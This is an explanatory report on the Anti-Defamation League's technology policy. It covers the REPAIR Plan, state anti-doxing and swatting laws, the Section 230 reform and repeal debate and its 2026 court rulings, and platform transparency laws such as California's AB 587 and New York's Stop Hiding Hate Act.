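# The Anti-Defamation League's technology policy: platform accountability, Section 230 and AI regulation

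## The ADL and its REPAIR Plan

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is a US organisation that has fought antisemitism since 1913. It also tracks violent extremists, helps police investigate them and lobbies on civil rights. Much of its internet-related work is done by the Center for Technology and Society (CTS), which it opened in Silicon Valley in 2017. In *Social Media Platforms and the Amplification of Domestic Extremism*, CTS vice president David Sifry (2021) told the Senate that the center works on policy, research, advocacy, incident response and product development. CTS also runs two national surveys a year, one of Americans about hate and harassment on social media and the other of people who play online games (ADL, 2023).

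Before the ADL published a plan for legislators, it put pressure on Facebook through its advertisers. In June 2020 it joined the NAACP, Color of Change and six other groups in a coalition called Stop Hate for Profit, which asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July. The ADL's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt (2021), told a House subcommittee in *Holding Big Tech Accountable* that more than 1,200 did so. Facebook then tightened its rules on militias, on the "boogaloo" movement (whose followers talk of a second civil war) and on Holocaust denial. Greenblatt credits the campaign, though Facebook had other reasons to act in an election year.

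Greenblatt concluded from this success that self-regulation "will never work" if companies change their rules only when bad publicity forces them to. Enforcement also lagged. A year after Facebook banned Holocaust denial, the ADL found that most of the offending posts still on the site predated the ban.

The ADL announced the REPAIR Plan on 24 March 2021, together with a YouGov survey of 2,251 American adults. The ADL (2021) reported that 41 percent had experienced online hate or harassment at some point, and 27 percent had experienced a severe form, such as stalking or physical threats. The figure for severe harassment had been 28 percent a year earlier, so a year of new platform policies had made little visible difference. Seventy-seven percent of respondents wanted laws to hold platforms accountable for recommending extremist groups to their users.

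### What US law already protects

Two bodies of law limit what such a plan can require. One is Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Suppose a man writes on Facebook that a local baker poisons her customers, knowing this is false. The baker can sue him for defamation, but she generally cannot sue Facebook, even if she reported the post and Facebook left it up. If a newspaper had printed the same accusation in a letter from him, she could sue the newspaper as well. Section 230 also protects a service that removes posts in good faith. It does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims. The ADL calls the result "near-total immunity" for unlawful user content and wants Congress to narrow it.

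The other limit is the First Amendment, which protects most hateful speech. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Matal v. Tam* (2017) that American law has no general exception for it. The exceptions are narrow: true threats, defamation, and incitement that is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A post claiming that Jews secretly run the banks is legal, while one urging a crowd outside a synagogue to burn it down now probably is not. Congress cannot order Facebook to delete the post about the banks, but Facebook can delete it because it is a private company.

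This is why the ADL makes one set of demands to government and another to platforms. It also limits what changing Section 230 could achieve, because nobody can win a lawsuit over a post that breaks no law.

### The 2021 plan

The initials of the original plan's six headings spell REPAIR. The ADL's *Repairing Our Internet Ecosystem to Push Hate and Extremism Back* lists the following demands under each heading.

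| Heading | Demands on government | Demands on platforms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation and reform | Reform Section 230 without eliminating it. Require regular reports, more transparency and independent audits of content moderation, algorithms and engagement features. | Disclose what algorithms and engagement features do, accept outside verification, and involve the communities that hate targets. |
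| Enforcement at scale | Hold platforms accountable for adopting anti-hate policies and enforcing them consistently, whoever the poster or target is. | Enforce those policies at scale. Report on how product features and uneven enforcement, such as different standards for elected officials, fuel hate. |
| People over profit | Look at how engagement-driven business models affect consumers and advertisers, and at the part played by algorithmic amplification and monopoly power. | Stop recommending groups or content associated with hate, misinformation or conspiracies, even if engagement falls. Spend more on moderation and on help for victims. |
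| Access to justice | Close gaps in state and federal law on doxing, swatting and the sharing of intimate images without consent. | Give users working tools to protect themselves and report abuse. Take seriously harmful content down at once. |
| Interrupting disinformation | Investigate product designs that extremists exploit, and support research on countering disinformation and radicalisation. | Build products to be "anti-hate by design", and invest in ways to draw people back from radicalisation. |
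| Research and innovation | Focus on research into how to measure online hate, hate in games, deepfakes, the funding of hate sites and the link between online hate speech and hate crimes. | The same research agenda. |

The ADL wants government to change Section 230, require reports and audits, and close gaps in criminal and civil law, all of which a legislature can vote on. California tried requiring reports in a law known as AB 587. The ADL is less concrete under "people over profit", where it mostly wants officials to pay attention to a problem.

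"Enforcement at scale" is the most constitutionally difficult part of the plan. A platform may choose to ban legal but hateful posts, but a government that penalises it for not doing so is using the platform to restrict speech that the government could not punish directly. The short statement of the plan does not explain how a law would avoid this problem. In calling for Section 230 reform, the ADL does specify that it must not lead to "overbroad suppression of free speech" or entrench the largest companies.

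### The revised headings

The ADL later rewrote the plan. The revised page's six headings begin, in order, with the verbs "reorient", "expose", "put", "advocate", "interrupt" and "regulate". Regulation moved from first place to last, but this is weak evidence of a change in priorities because the headings still spell REPAIR.

The revised REPAIR Plan keeps the "People over profit" and disinformation headings almost unchanged. "Access to justice" has become advocacy for targets. Two new headings, one about the government's own organisation and resources and the other about exposing what platforms do, replace "Enforcement at scale" and "research and innovation". The statement of aims now puts antisemitism first, where the original referred to "hate and extremism". The revised page lists no demands under its headings, so it is unclear whether the ADL dropped its call for consistent enforcement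 or included it under "regulate platforms".

The revised page has no date, but its present form probably dates from 2024 or very early 2025. It links to ADL reports from 2024, and an ADL action page from about February 2025 describes the plan in nearly the same words. The headings could be older than the links. In June 2026 the ADL's site still carried the original version too, with its 2021 headings, on a page called *The REPAIR Plan*.

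### Laws against the people who do the harassing

One part of the plan targets individual users, which avoids the argument over platforms. Doxing means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others will harm or harass them. Swatting means reporting a fake emergency to send armed police to the victim's home. Since 2019 the ADL has campaigned for laws against both, mainly state by state, under the name Backspace Hate. At the campaign's public launch, the ADL (2020) argued that common harassment tactics were not crimes in "far too many states".

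The campaign's first win was in Washington state. Swatters there had targeted a television reporter and members of the ADL's Seattle office, among others, according to Cascade PBS (2020). The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SHB 2632* (2020) records supporters' testimony that the state had eight swatting cases in total up to 2017 and then 60 in two years. The new law raised false reporting from a gross misdemeanor to a felony where the caller acts recklessly and the police response injures someone. It set a maximum sentence of ten years in prison if someone dies and let victims sue. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and the governor signed it in April 2020. An ADL email to supporters, *44% of us have been harassed* (2020), described the law as "modeled on ADL's proposed language".

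The ADL's part in Nevada's doxing law is better documented because the bill's sponsor, Assemblywoman Rochelle Nguyen, acknowledged it publicly. The Nevada Senate Committee on Judiciary's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Judiciary* (2021) show that she told senators she had worked with the ADL on the bill and let the organisation's lawyer, Beth Holtzman, answer some of their questions. After the governor signed the bill in June 2021, the ADL claimed in *Nevada Anti-Doxing Bill Signed into Law* (2021) to have had "a significant role drafting" it.

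The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 296* (2021) lets a victim sue a person who publishes their identifying information without consent. The victim must prove that the poster either intended to aid a crime likely to cause death, injury or stalking, or intended harm while knowing of that danger or recklessly ignoring it. The post must also either put a reasonable person in fear of such an outcome or cause it. The law exempts reports of unlawful conduct and good-faith speech on public issues. It also protects platforms from liability for content that somebody else provided, and it uses Section 230's definition of an online service.

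The intent test matters to the ADL because its own researchers identify extremists by name. Nguyen told the committee that the bill would not affect that work. The American Civil Liberties Union of Nevada took a neutral position, satisfied that officials could not use the law to punish protected speech. The opposition came from the police, who wanted criminal penalties and disliked an exemption for material showing officers on duty. One senator asked why victims needed a new law when they could already sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Holtzman answered that they could, but that courts struggle to fit online abuse into older categories. When asked whether victims in other states had won damages under similar laws, she said those laws were too new to have been tested in court.

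California followed with AB 1979, which lets doxing victims sue for up to $30,000. The ADL co-sponsored the bill, as Jenna Peterson reported in *Give doxxing victims the right to sue*, and it had no recorded opposition. It took effect in January 2025, according to the Office of Assemblymember Chris Ward (2024), who wrote the bill. Laws like these attract far less resistance than measures aimed at platforms, probably because they punish conduct that few people defend.

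### How the ADL thinks the harm happens

The ADL bases its demands on platforms on a causal argument that Greenblatt and Sifry both made to Congress in 2021. Social networks earn money from advertising, so they want people to stay as long as possible. Their algorithms therefore promote whatever users are likely to click, share or argue with. Hateful and conspiratorial posts draw these reactions, so they reach more people. Some of those people are drawn into communities where such material is normal, and a few become violent.

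The ADL has decent evidence for the first part of its argument, that platforms help harmful content spread. The best evidence comes from internal Facebook documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. In them, staff wrote that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement "are a significant part of why" hate speech, divisive politics and misinformation "flourish". Platforms can also reduce the amount of such content. Twitter removed 70,000 accounts tied to the QAnon conspiracy theory after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and the ADL measured a 73 percent drop in QAnon hashtags. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has disputed that the company profited from disinformation.

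The step from exposure to violence is much weaker. In *Hate Crimes and the Rise of White Nationalism*, Eileen Hershenov (2019) of the ADL pointed to the men who murdered worshippers at a Pittsburgh synagogue and at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The Pittsburgh killer was active on Gab and the Christchurch killer on 8chan. Hershenov calls both sites fringe communities, and she describes immersion among like-minded people rather than a mainstream advertising business steering its users towards hate. Sifry tried to connect the two by arguing that big platforms are a gateway to small ones. ADL researchers had counted more than 112,000 tweets linking to Gab in eleven weeks of 2021, but the count does not show who followed the links or what happened to those people afterwards.

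Lauren Krapf, also of the ADL, told California senators that over 70 percent of the people who stormed the Capitol were not self-identified extremists, and that lies promoted by algorithms had motivated them. The percentage does not establish that motive, since they could have heard the same claims about a stolen election on television or from the president.

The main doubt is that people who already hold hateful views may simply seek out hateful material. In an ADL-backed study, Brendan Nyhan, a Dartmouth professor and ADL fellow, tracked what a diverse group of participants watched on YouTube. About 9 percent had seen at least one video from an extremist channel, and 22 percent had seen one from an "alternative" channel, a category that can lead viewers to more extreme material. Watching such videos made further recommendations of the same kind more likely, which fits the ADL's account.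 But a small, highly engaged group did most of the watching, and people with negative racial views watched most often. Greenblatt partly concedes the point when he reports the study. He says that somebody who watches cat videos may never be pushed towards extremism, while people with existing racial or gender resentment can get caught in a loop. This is narrower than his opening claim that a "nonstop drumbeat" of online hate radicalises Americans at large.

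The ADL's 2021 research agenda included the connection between online hate speech and hate crimes, so it evidently considered the question open. The answer matters more for some of its demands than for others. If recommendations turn ordinary users into extremists, rules on algorithmic amplification could prevent attacks. If extremists mostly find each other on their own, the same rules would do less to prevent violence, though they could still reduce the abuse other users face. The ADL considers that abuse harmful even when no violence follows, because harassment drives its targets offline.

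## Section 230: reform, repeal or leave it alone

If Facebook recommends a violent group to a man and he goes on to hurt someone, Section 230 usually prevents the victim from suing Facebook.

In his December 2021 testimony to the House, Greenblatt asked Congress to "reform, not eliminate" Section 230. He wanted changes aimed at targeted advertising, "egregious harms", and unlawful activity that leads to violence with the help of algorithms. He also kept the REPAIR Plan's two limits, that reform should not suppress speech or entrench the largest companies, which can best afford to fight off frivolous lawsuits. He did not define "egregious" or offer statutory wording, so legislators would still have to draft the specifics.

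Greenblatt also conceded that reform would probably do little about hate that is "lawful but awful". This is why he wanted audits and regular reports as well, and called Section 230 reform one step in a longer process.

### The ADL's argument in Gonzalez v. Google

The ADL set out its legal reasoning a year later, in a case about terrorism. Islamic State (ISIS) gunmen killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in November 2015. Her family sued Google, arguing that YouTube had helped ISIS by recommending its videos. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 barred most of the claims, and the Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling. In *Brief of Anti-Defamation League as Amicus Curiae in Support of Neither Party*, the ADL's lawyers, Freeman, Hershenov and Krapf (2022), asked the justices to treat two parts of Section 230 differently.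 Subsection (c)(1) says that nobody may treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of what someone else provided. The ADL thought lower courts had stretched this to cover platforms' own conduct. Subsection (c)(2) protects good-faith decisions to restrict material, and the ADL wanted the Court to leave that protection alone.

Suppose an ISIS supporter uploads a recruitment video to YouTube. A man opens it from a link a friend sent him and later takes part in an attack. If a victim's family sues Google for leaving the video up, they are treating Google as the publisher of someone else's video. Section 230 bars the claim, and the ADL agrees that it should.

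Now suppose the man never looked for the video. He was watching news reports about Syria, and YouTube queued the ISIS video next because its software predicted he would keep watching. Under the ADL's reading, the family could sue over that choice because Google made it. They would still have to prove that the recommendation broke some law and contributed to the attack.

Some of the ADL's other examples are easier because Facebook made something of its own. Its software created business pages for al-Qaeda and ISIS, and compiled militants' photos into anniversary clips with a thank-you message from Facebook. When YouTube recommends a video, by contrast, everything in the video still comes from the uploader.

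The ADL's position is also hard to apply consistently to ranking. The ADL wants to protect platforms when they moderate, and it praised YouTube for making more than thirty changes to its recommendation engine to reduce harmful content. But lowering one video in a ranking raises another, so a court would have to protect the first effect and allow lawsuits over the second, even though both come from the same decision.

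The ADL's evidence that recommendations recruit people to violence is also sometimes weaker than it sounds. Freeman and colleagues describe a man who took part in the plot to kidnap Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, after Facebook recommended that he join the militia behind it. But according to the headline of the article they cite, he was an FBI informant who infiltrated the plot.

In May 2023, the Supreme Court decided *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a suit similar to *Gonzalez* over an ISIS attack in Istanbul. The justices unanimously held that running a general recommendation system that ISIS also used did not amount to knowingly aiding the attack. The Gonzalez family's claim had much the same weakness, so the Court sent their case back the same day without ruling on Section 230. This was a poor result for the ADL because the broad reading of Section 230 survived in the lower courts, and the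 justices had shown that victims can lose even when the law plays no part.

### The defenders' case

The best argument for leaving Section 230 alone is that it limits the cost of being sued. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, calls the early dismissal of bogus cases the law's "true benefit". Without it, a small review site sued by a restaurant owner over a customer's truthful complaint might eventually win under ordinary defamation law or the First Amendment, but only after paying lawyers for months. Google can afford that, but a site with three employees would probably delete the review.

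Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer now at Stanford, made this argument to the Senate Commerce Committee on 18 March 2026 (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). Her example was Veoh, a video site that competed with YouTube and went bankrupt while winning a copyright lawsuit. Section 230 does not cover copyright claims, so the example shows what litigation can do to a small company that lacks a quick way to get a lawsuit dismissed.

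Keller also argues that liability leads platforms to remove too much. They already receive huge numbers of false copyright complaints and have strong incentives to comply. If Congress removed protection only for recommendations, YouTube could keep a risky video on its site but stop recommending it. Keller said that at least 70 percent of YouTube views came from recommendations at the time of *Gonzalez*, so this would hide the video from most of its audience. She expected the affected content to include accusations against powerful people and videos criticising immigration enforcement. Greenblatt's two limits show that he saw both dangers, but he did not explain how a law would avoid them.

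Defenders of Section 230 accept that it should have limits. Keller criticised a ruling that protected Facebook from a suit alleging that it let advertisers choose by race who saw housing ads. The advertiser had uploaded a lawful apartment listing, and Facebook allegedly supplied the targeting that made it illegal. She and Greenblatt therefore hold similar views on targeted advertising, but they disagree about whether recommending somebody's post is also Facebook's own act.

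Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute thinks that line is very hard to draw. She told the senators that newspapers amplify a story when they give it a prominent headline, and that nobody doubts this is publishing. She would rather make the largest platforms' protection conditional on transparency, privacy and users' ability to take their contacts to a rival service. Her proposal would give the ADL some of the openness it wants without asking courts to decide which recommendations are unlawful.

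### The case for repeal

In December 2025, Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would repeal all of Section 230 two years after enactment. The delay is meant as a deadline for negotiation. In *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), published by Durbin's office, co-sponsor Richard Blumenthal describes an ultimatum to the industry to negotiate sensible reforms now or lose the immunity for good. Congress has not amended Section 230 since 2018, despite years of complaints from both parties, so it is reasonable to think that only a deadline would produce a deal.

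Supporters of repeal also argue that it would be fairer. Amy Klobuchar, another co-sponsor, says that parents should be able to sue a platform that harms their child, as they could sue the maker of nearly any other product. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the March hearing that Section 230 settled legal questions before anyone understood the industry. Without it, he said, judges could have worked out rules case by case, and the First Amendment would still have protected lawful speech.

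Full repeal would be a particular problem for the ADL because it would also delete (c)(2). Before Congress passed Section 230, a New York court held the online service Prodigy liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The ruling gave other services a reason not to moderate at all. Freeman and colleagues told the Supreme Court that any cut to the protection for moderation would increase hate online. Not all of the bill's sponsors share that worry. Marsha Blackburn supports repeal because she believes platforms use Section 230 to silence conservatives, and she would presumably welcome less of the moderation that the ADL wants platforms to expand.

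The sponsors listed fifteen endorsers, mainly child-safety and conservative groups. The ADL is not among them, though this does not show that it opposes the bill. But in 2021 and 2022 it argued for narrowing Section 230, which is hard to reconcile with abolishing the law.

The ADL may overrate what (c)(2) achieves, though. Its lawyers reported that the share of ADL-flagged tweets that Twitter acted on fell from 60 percent to 30 percent after Elon Musk took over. Section 230, which protects companies that choose to moderate but does not make them do so, had not changed.

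### The child-safety cases of 2026

The March hearing produced no agreement on what to change. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, had once called for total repeal but now feared it would lead to more censorship. Brian Schatz, its senior Democrat, called it "preposterous" to treat the law as untouchable, but he also preferred reform to repeal. The discussion was mostly about children, and parents whose children had died by suicide attended. Antisemitism came up when Senator Jacky Rosen asked about Grok, xAI's chatbot, which raises the separate question of whether Section 230 covers chatbots.

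Later that month a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. According to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026), the jury awarded $3 million to a young woman who said social media addiction had led to her depression. A New Mexico jury also found against Meta in March, in a child safety case the state had brought.

Neither case was about hate, and the reasoning that got the California suit past Section 230 is hard to apply to hateful posts, because someone harmed by them cannot argue that the content was irrelevant. Matthew Bergman, whose law firm was behind the suit, told the senators that his clients sue over features such as infinite scroll and streaks. He said the posts could be "moon beams and rainbows" as long as the child became addicted. According to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram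 Addiction Suit* (2026), the highest court in Massachusetts accepted a similar distinction in April, when it let the state sue over Instagram because the alleged harm came from the platform's design and not from the content of the posts.

On 10 August the Ninth Circuit ruled on Meta's appeal in thousands of further addiction lawsuits. Meta had asked the trial judge to dismiss them but succeeded on only some claims. It appealed immediately, arguing that Section 230 gave it a right not to face trial. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms*, published by FindLaw, the court held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. The judges noted that Congress has expressly granted immunity from suit in other laws but not in this one. Meta must therefore wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. The court did not decide whether Section 230 covers the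 features in dispute.

Unlike the verdicts, this ruling also affects lawsuits about hate, because it applies to any Section 230 defence in the Ninth Circuit's federal courts. Masnick thinks it removes the part of the law that mattered. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, predicts that services will delete users' posts in response to spurious legal threats. Both have a point about small companies, which could now face a ruinous trial because one judge made a mistake. But a company can still ask for early dismissal, and most bogus cases should still be dismissed then. The Tenth Circuit, which covers states from Oklahoma to Utah, adopted the same rule in 2016.

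### The Rohingya case

The 2026 ruling that matters most to the ADL's argument is *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, which the Ninth Circuit issued on 28 April, with opinions by Judges Nelson and Berzon. The case concerned the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Two women whom attackers had driven from their homes sought at least $150 billion on behalf of a larger group. They alleged that Facebook promoted hateful posts because these kept people on the site, and that the resulting likes and comments encouraged users to write more such posts.

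In the court's example of how this would work, a user posts a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry, then a false claim that the Rohingya are plotting against Buddhists. The second post gets angry comments and shares, so Facebook shows it to more people, and the user learns to stop posting recipes. This closely resembles the ADL's account of how platforms spread hate, and the ADL had cited the Rohingya genocide in its *Gonzalez* brief.

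The plaintiffs lost because the Ninth Circuit's precedents treat matching users with content as publishing, even when users never asked for that content. Their argument that the algorithm was a defective product also failed, because the alleged defect lay in how Facebook promoted and demoted other people's posts. Eric Goldman, a law professor who defends Section 230, writes in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* (2026) that the facts "sound like a straightforward Section 230 situation".

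But all three judges said the precedents were wrong. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* quotes Marsha Berzon as saying that recommending content and contacts by algorithm falls outside the "publishing role" that Section 230 protects, a view William Fletcher shared. Both would have ruled that Section 230 did not bar the claims. Ryan Nelson would withdraw protection from modern personalised recommendations, though perhaps not from the older system that Facebook allegedly used in Myanmar. In May, the plaintiffs asked for a rehearing before eleven judges, which Meta opposed in June.

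Another appeals court had already moved towards the ADL's reading. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit let a mother sue after TikTok recommended a "blackout challenge" video to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The judges treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, relying on the Supreme Court's view in *Moody v. NetChoice* that curating posts can be expression. This reasoning helps plaintiffs get past Section 230, which shields platforms only from liability for other people's speech, but it also strengthens platforms' claim to First Amendment protection.

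The Rohingya plaintiffs' claim about Facebook's reporting tools might have done better than the rest of their complaint. The plaintiffs said users in Myanmar could post in Burmese but could report posts only in English. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit had let a claim over Twitter's reporting tools proceed despite Section 230. The Rohingya plaintiffs barely argued the point on appeal, so the judges held that they had forfeited it. The ADL has long asked platforms for working reporting tools, and lawsuits over broken ones may be easier to win than lawsuits over recommendations.

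### Would liability reduce hate?

Greenblatt's concession about lawful hate would remain true even if the ADL's reading were accepted everywhere. Congress could not get around this limit by ordering platforms to show such posts to fewer people. Keller told the senators that the Supreme Court applies the same scrutiny to a law that makes speech harder to distribute as to one that bans it.

The ADL's best answer is that liability could work indirectly. A company that fears lawsuits over terrorist recruitment might rely less on engagement to rank posts, and lawful hate would then spread less too. That is plausible, but the addiction verdicts do not test it, because companies could respond to them by changing notifications or scrolling for children without changing how they rank posts.

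Plenty of online abuse is unlawful, and platforms often leave it up. According to Freeman and colleagues, when users reported physical threats in 2022, platforms deleted the posts only 19 percent of the time. But a man who threatens a woman usually sends her the threat himself, without an algorithm recommending it to anyone. Her complaint against the platform would be that it left the threat up, and the ADL would keep Section 230's protection for that. Its reform would cover only material that is both illegal and promoted by an algorithm, such as some terrorist propaganda and incitement, and most online hate is neither.

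## Laws that make platforms report how they moderate

Because most hateful posts are legal, the ADL also wants laws that make platforms publish what they do about them. If Instagram forbids Holocaust denial, for example, the ADL thinks California can require its owner, Meta, to publish that rule and report how many posts it has acted on. If Meta reported removing 200 posts in six months while researchers could still find thousands, users and advertisers would see that it was barely enforcing the rule.

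The largest platforms already publish some figures voluntarily. The ADL's *AB 587*, a fact sheet on the California bill of that name, calls such reports "confusing, uninformative, and evasive". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 587 (Gabriel)* (2022) quotes a joint statement in which the ADL, the NAACP and other groups argued that, with a law, consumers could make informed choices about platforms, and researchers and legislators could work out how to respond to online hate.

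### What AB 587 required

The committee's analysis of AB 587 names the ADL as the bill's sponsor, which in California means an outside group that proposes a bill or leads the effort to pass it. A later analysis for the full Senate, the California Legislature's *AB 587* (2022), lists the ADL as the bill's source. Neither document shows who wrote which clause. An earlier bill to make platforms disclose whether they had a misinformation policy failed in 2020.

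Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel introduced AB 587 in 2021, after the attack on the Capitol. The bill stalled under industry opposition but passed the next year, after more than 80 groups lobbied for it, according to the California State Assembly (2022). The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2022) shows that legislators made some late concessions, cutting the number of reports from four a year to two and dropping a requirement for training materials. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2022.

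The law covers social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Each must post its terms of service, explain how users can flag a post, and list what it may do about posts or users that break its rules. It must also send a report twice a year to the state's attorney general, who publishes it.

The disputed parts of that report concerned hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. Legislators later added the distribution of controlled substances. For hate speech, Facebook would have had to state whether its terms defined it and, if so, how. It would also have had to describe its policies on hate speech and report how many posts were flagged, how many it acted on and removed, how often people viewed and shared the posts it acted on, and how often users appealed successfully. Most of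 these figures had to be broken down further, for example by whether a user, an employee or software had flagged the post. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, counted at least 161 required disclosures in the original version.

Under AB 587, a company that failed to post its terms, missed a report or materially misrepresented something in one could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day. The law did not penalise companies for moderating too little, so a company with no rule against hate speech could report that it had none.

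The figures would have been hard to compare without each company's definition of hate speech, so the definitions were essential to the ADL's purpose. If one network counted only racial slurs and flagged 10,000 posts, while another also counted conspiracy theories about Jews and flagged a million, the second would look worse but might have much less hate speech.

The reports would also have left out some of the information the ADL most wanted. The ADL told the committee that, according to Facebook's researchers, 64 percent of people who joined an extremist group on the platform did so only because the algorithm recommended it. AB 587 would not have required Facebook to publish that figure, because its reporting requirements covered posts that companies had flagged, not what they recommended.

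### The case against it

X Corp., which owns the former Twitter, sued over AB 587 in September 2023, arguing mainly that the law compelled speech. If X tells California whether its definition of misinformation covers claims that fraud decided an election, for example, it angers either people who believe those claims or people who think they are dangerous. X might reasonably prefer to say nothing, and the First Amendment generally protects that choice too.

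X also argued that officials wanted the resulting criticism to push companies into changing their rules. Goldman considers this effect on editorial choices the law's real flaw. Suppose California made newspapers report how they define "misinformation" and how many readers' letters they rejected as misinformation. An attorney general who disliked a paper's coverage could investigate whether its answers were complete, and the editor might start choosing letters with that investigation in mind.

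NetChoice, a technology trade group, raised a more practical objection, warning that detailed disclosures would let bad actors reverse-engineer moderation systems and evade them. That worry is reasonable for detection methods, but publishing a definition of harassment or the number of posts removed would reveal very little.

### X Corp. v. Bonta

California replied that the law only made companies describe policies they already had. In December 2023 the trial judge, William Shubb, agreed and refused to block the law. He applied a lenient test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising. The test generally lets a state make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Shubb reasoned that a report about a controversial subject is not necessarily controversial.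 He also rejected X's claim that Section 230 preempted the law, because the law penalized companies for failing to disclose, not for their moderation decisions.

The Ninth Circuit reversed him in September 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) wrote that the lenient test did not apply because the disputed reports were not commercial speech. They were not advertisements, and they would reveal a company's views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". Smith accepted that consumers might find the information useful but did not think this was enough. He reasoned that some users would also like to know the political affiliations of a platform's managers, but a state could not demand those under a lenient test just by calling it transparency.

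Because the disputed provisions singled out particular subjects, they had to pass strict scrutiny, which meant California had to show that they were narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. California did not argue that its law could survive that test, so the choice of test decided the appeal. Smith thought the state had less intrusive options, such as asking whether a company moderated a category without asking it to define the category, or requiring a sample of removed posts. But he declined to say whether those options would be constitutional, and Goldman reasonably asks whether they count as alternatives if they might be unconstitutional.

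Two weeks before the Ninth Circuit heard the case, the Supreme Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice*, about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate. The justices treated curation as expression, and they sent both cases back because the lower courts had ruled on the laws as a whole without considering their full range of applications. Smith therefore first asked whether X could challenge AB 587 on behalf of every company the law covered. He concluded that X could, because every company would have to answer the same questions about the same subjects.

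*Moody* had less influence on the compelled speech ruling. The justices had indicated that courts should ask whether required disclosures "unduly burden expression", and Goldman criticises Smith for not doing so. He would have preferred a ruling based on the burden to publishers, and warns that Smith's narrower reasoning leaves other courts room to uphold similar laws.

The parties settled in February 2025. Goldman's *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law* reports that California agreed that three provisions violated the First Amendment and paid X $345,576 towards its costs. X dropped its challenge to the rest. Frankfurt Kurnit's *X'ed Out* (2025) reports that the court entered final judgment on 4 March.

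| Provision | What it requires | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 22676 | Post the terms of service, with the process for flagging posts, commitments on response times and a list of possible penalties for users. | In force |
| Section 22677(a)(1) and (2) | Send the attorney general the current terms and describe any changes since the last report. | In force |
| Section 22677(a)(3) | State whether the terms define each named category, and give the definitions. | Permanently blocked |
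| Section 22677(a)(4)(A) | Describe existing policies on those categories. | Permanently blocked |
| Section 22677(a)(4)(B) to (E) | Explain how automated systems enforce the terms and when people review their decisions, how the company responds to user reports, how it would remove posts or act against users and groups, and in which languages it offers product features but not its terms. | In force |
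| Section 22677(a)(5) | Report figures on flagged posts in those categories, including removals, views, shares and appeals. | Permanently blocked |

The twice-yearly reports and the penalties also remain, but a company can now comply without mentioning hate. Goldman calls the law "a smoldering wreck" and expects companies to fill their reports with generalities. He thinks even the remaining requirement to give details about moderation is unconstitutional, though no court has ruled on that.

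### New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act

In 2024, New York passed a bill very similar to AB 587, with the same revenue threshold and maximum penalty. Its sponsors say it "was written in partnership with the Anti-Defamation League" (Hoylman-Sigal and Lee, 2024, *Letter to X Rejecting Their Meeting Request*). Companies must tell the state's attorney general twice a year whether and how they define hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and what they do about them.

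The sponsors sent their letter five days after the Ninth Circuit ruled against California. X had asked to discuss amendments, and they refused because of what they called a "disturbing record", including Elon Musk's own posts about elections and immigrants. They also said that the bill banned no speech and would let users choose platforms that suited their beliefs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December.

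The letter gives some support to the argument about official pressure, because two legislators turned away a company partly over its owner's opinions. *Social media must stop hiding hate*, an earlier op-ed by Richman, the ADL's regional director, and Hoylman-Sigal, the bill's Senate sponsor, also supports it. It said "we need those companies to shut down hate now". The ADL is free to campaign for that, but when a legislator says it about a bill he is sponsoring, it is harder to believe the bill is meant only to inform consumers. Such statements may not help X much in court, though, because Smith had refused to consider California officials' motives.

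X sued over New York's law in June 2025, and that October Attorney General Letitia James announced that companies must start reporting, according to The Post-Journal's *'Stop Hiding Hate' Act targets social media in state* (2025). X argued that the law was the same as California's in every way that mattered. Judge John Cronan dismissed the suit on 26 August 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Judge rejects Musk's X lawsuit over New York hate speech law* quotes him comparing the case to fast food, where Burger King chooses to sell higher-calorie meals than the salad chain Sweetgreen, "but the disclosure of calorie information remains purely factual".

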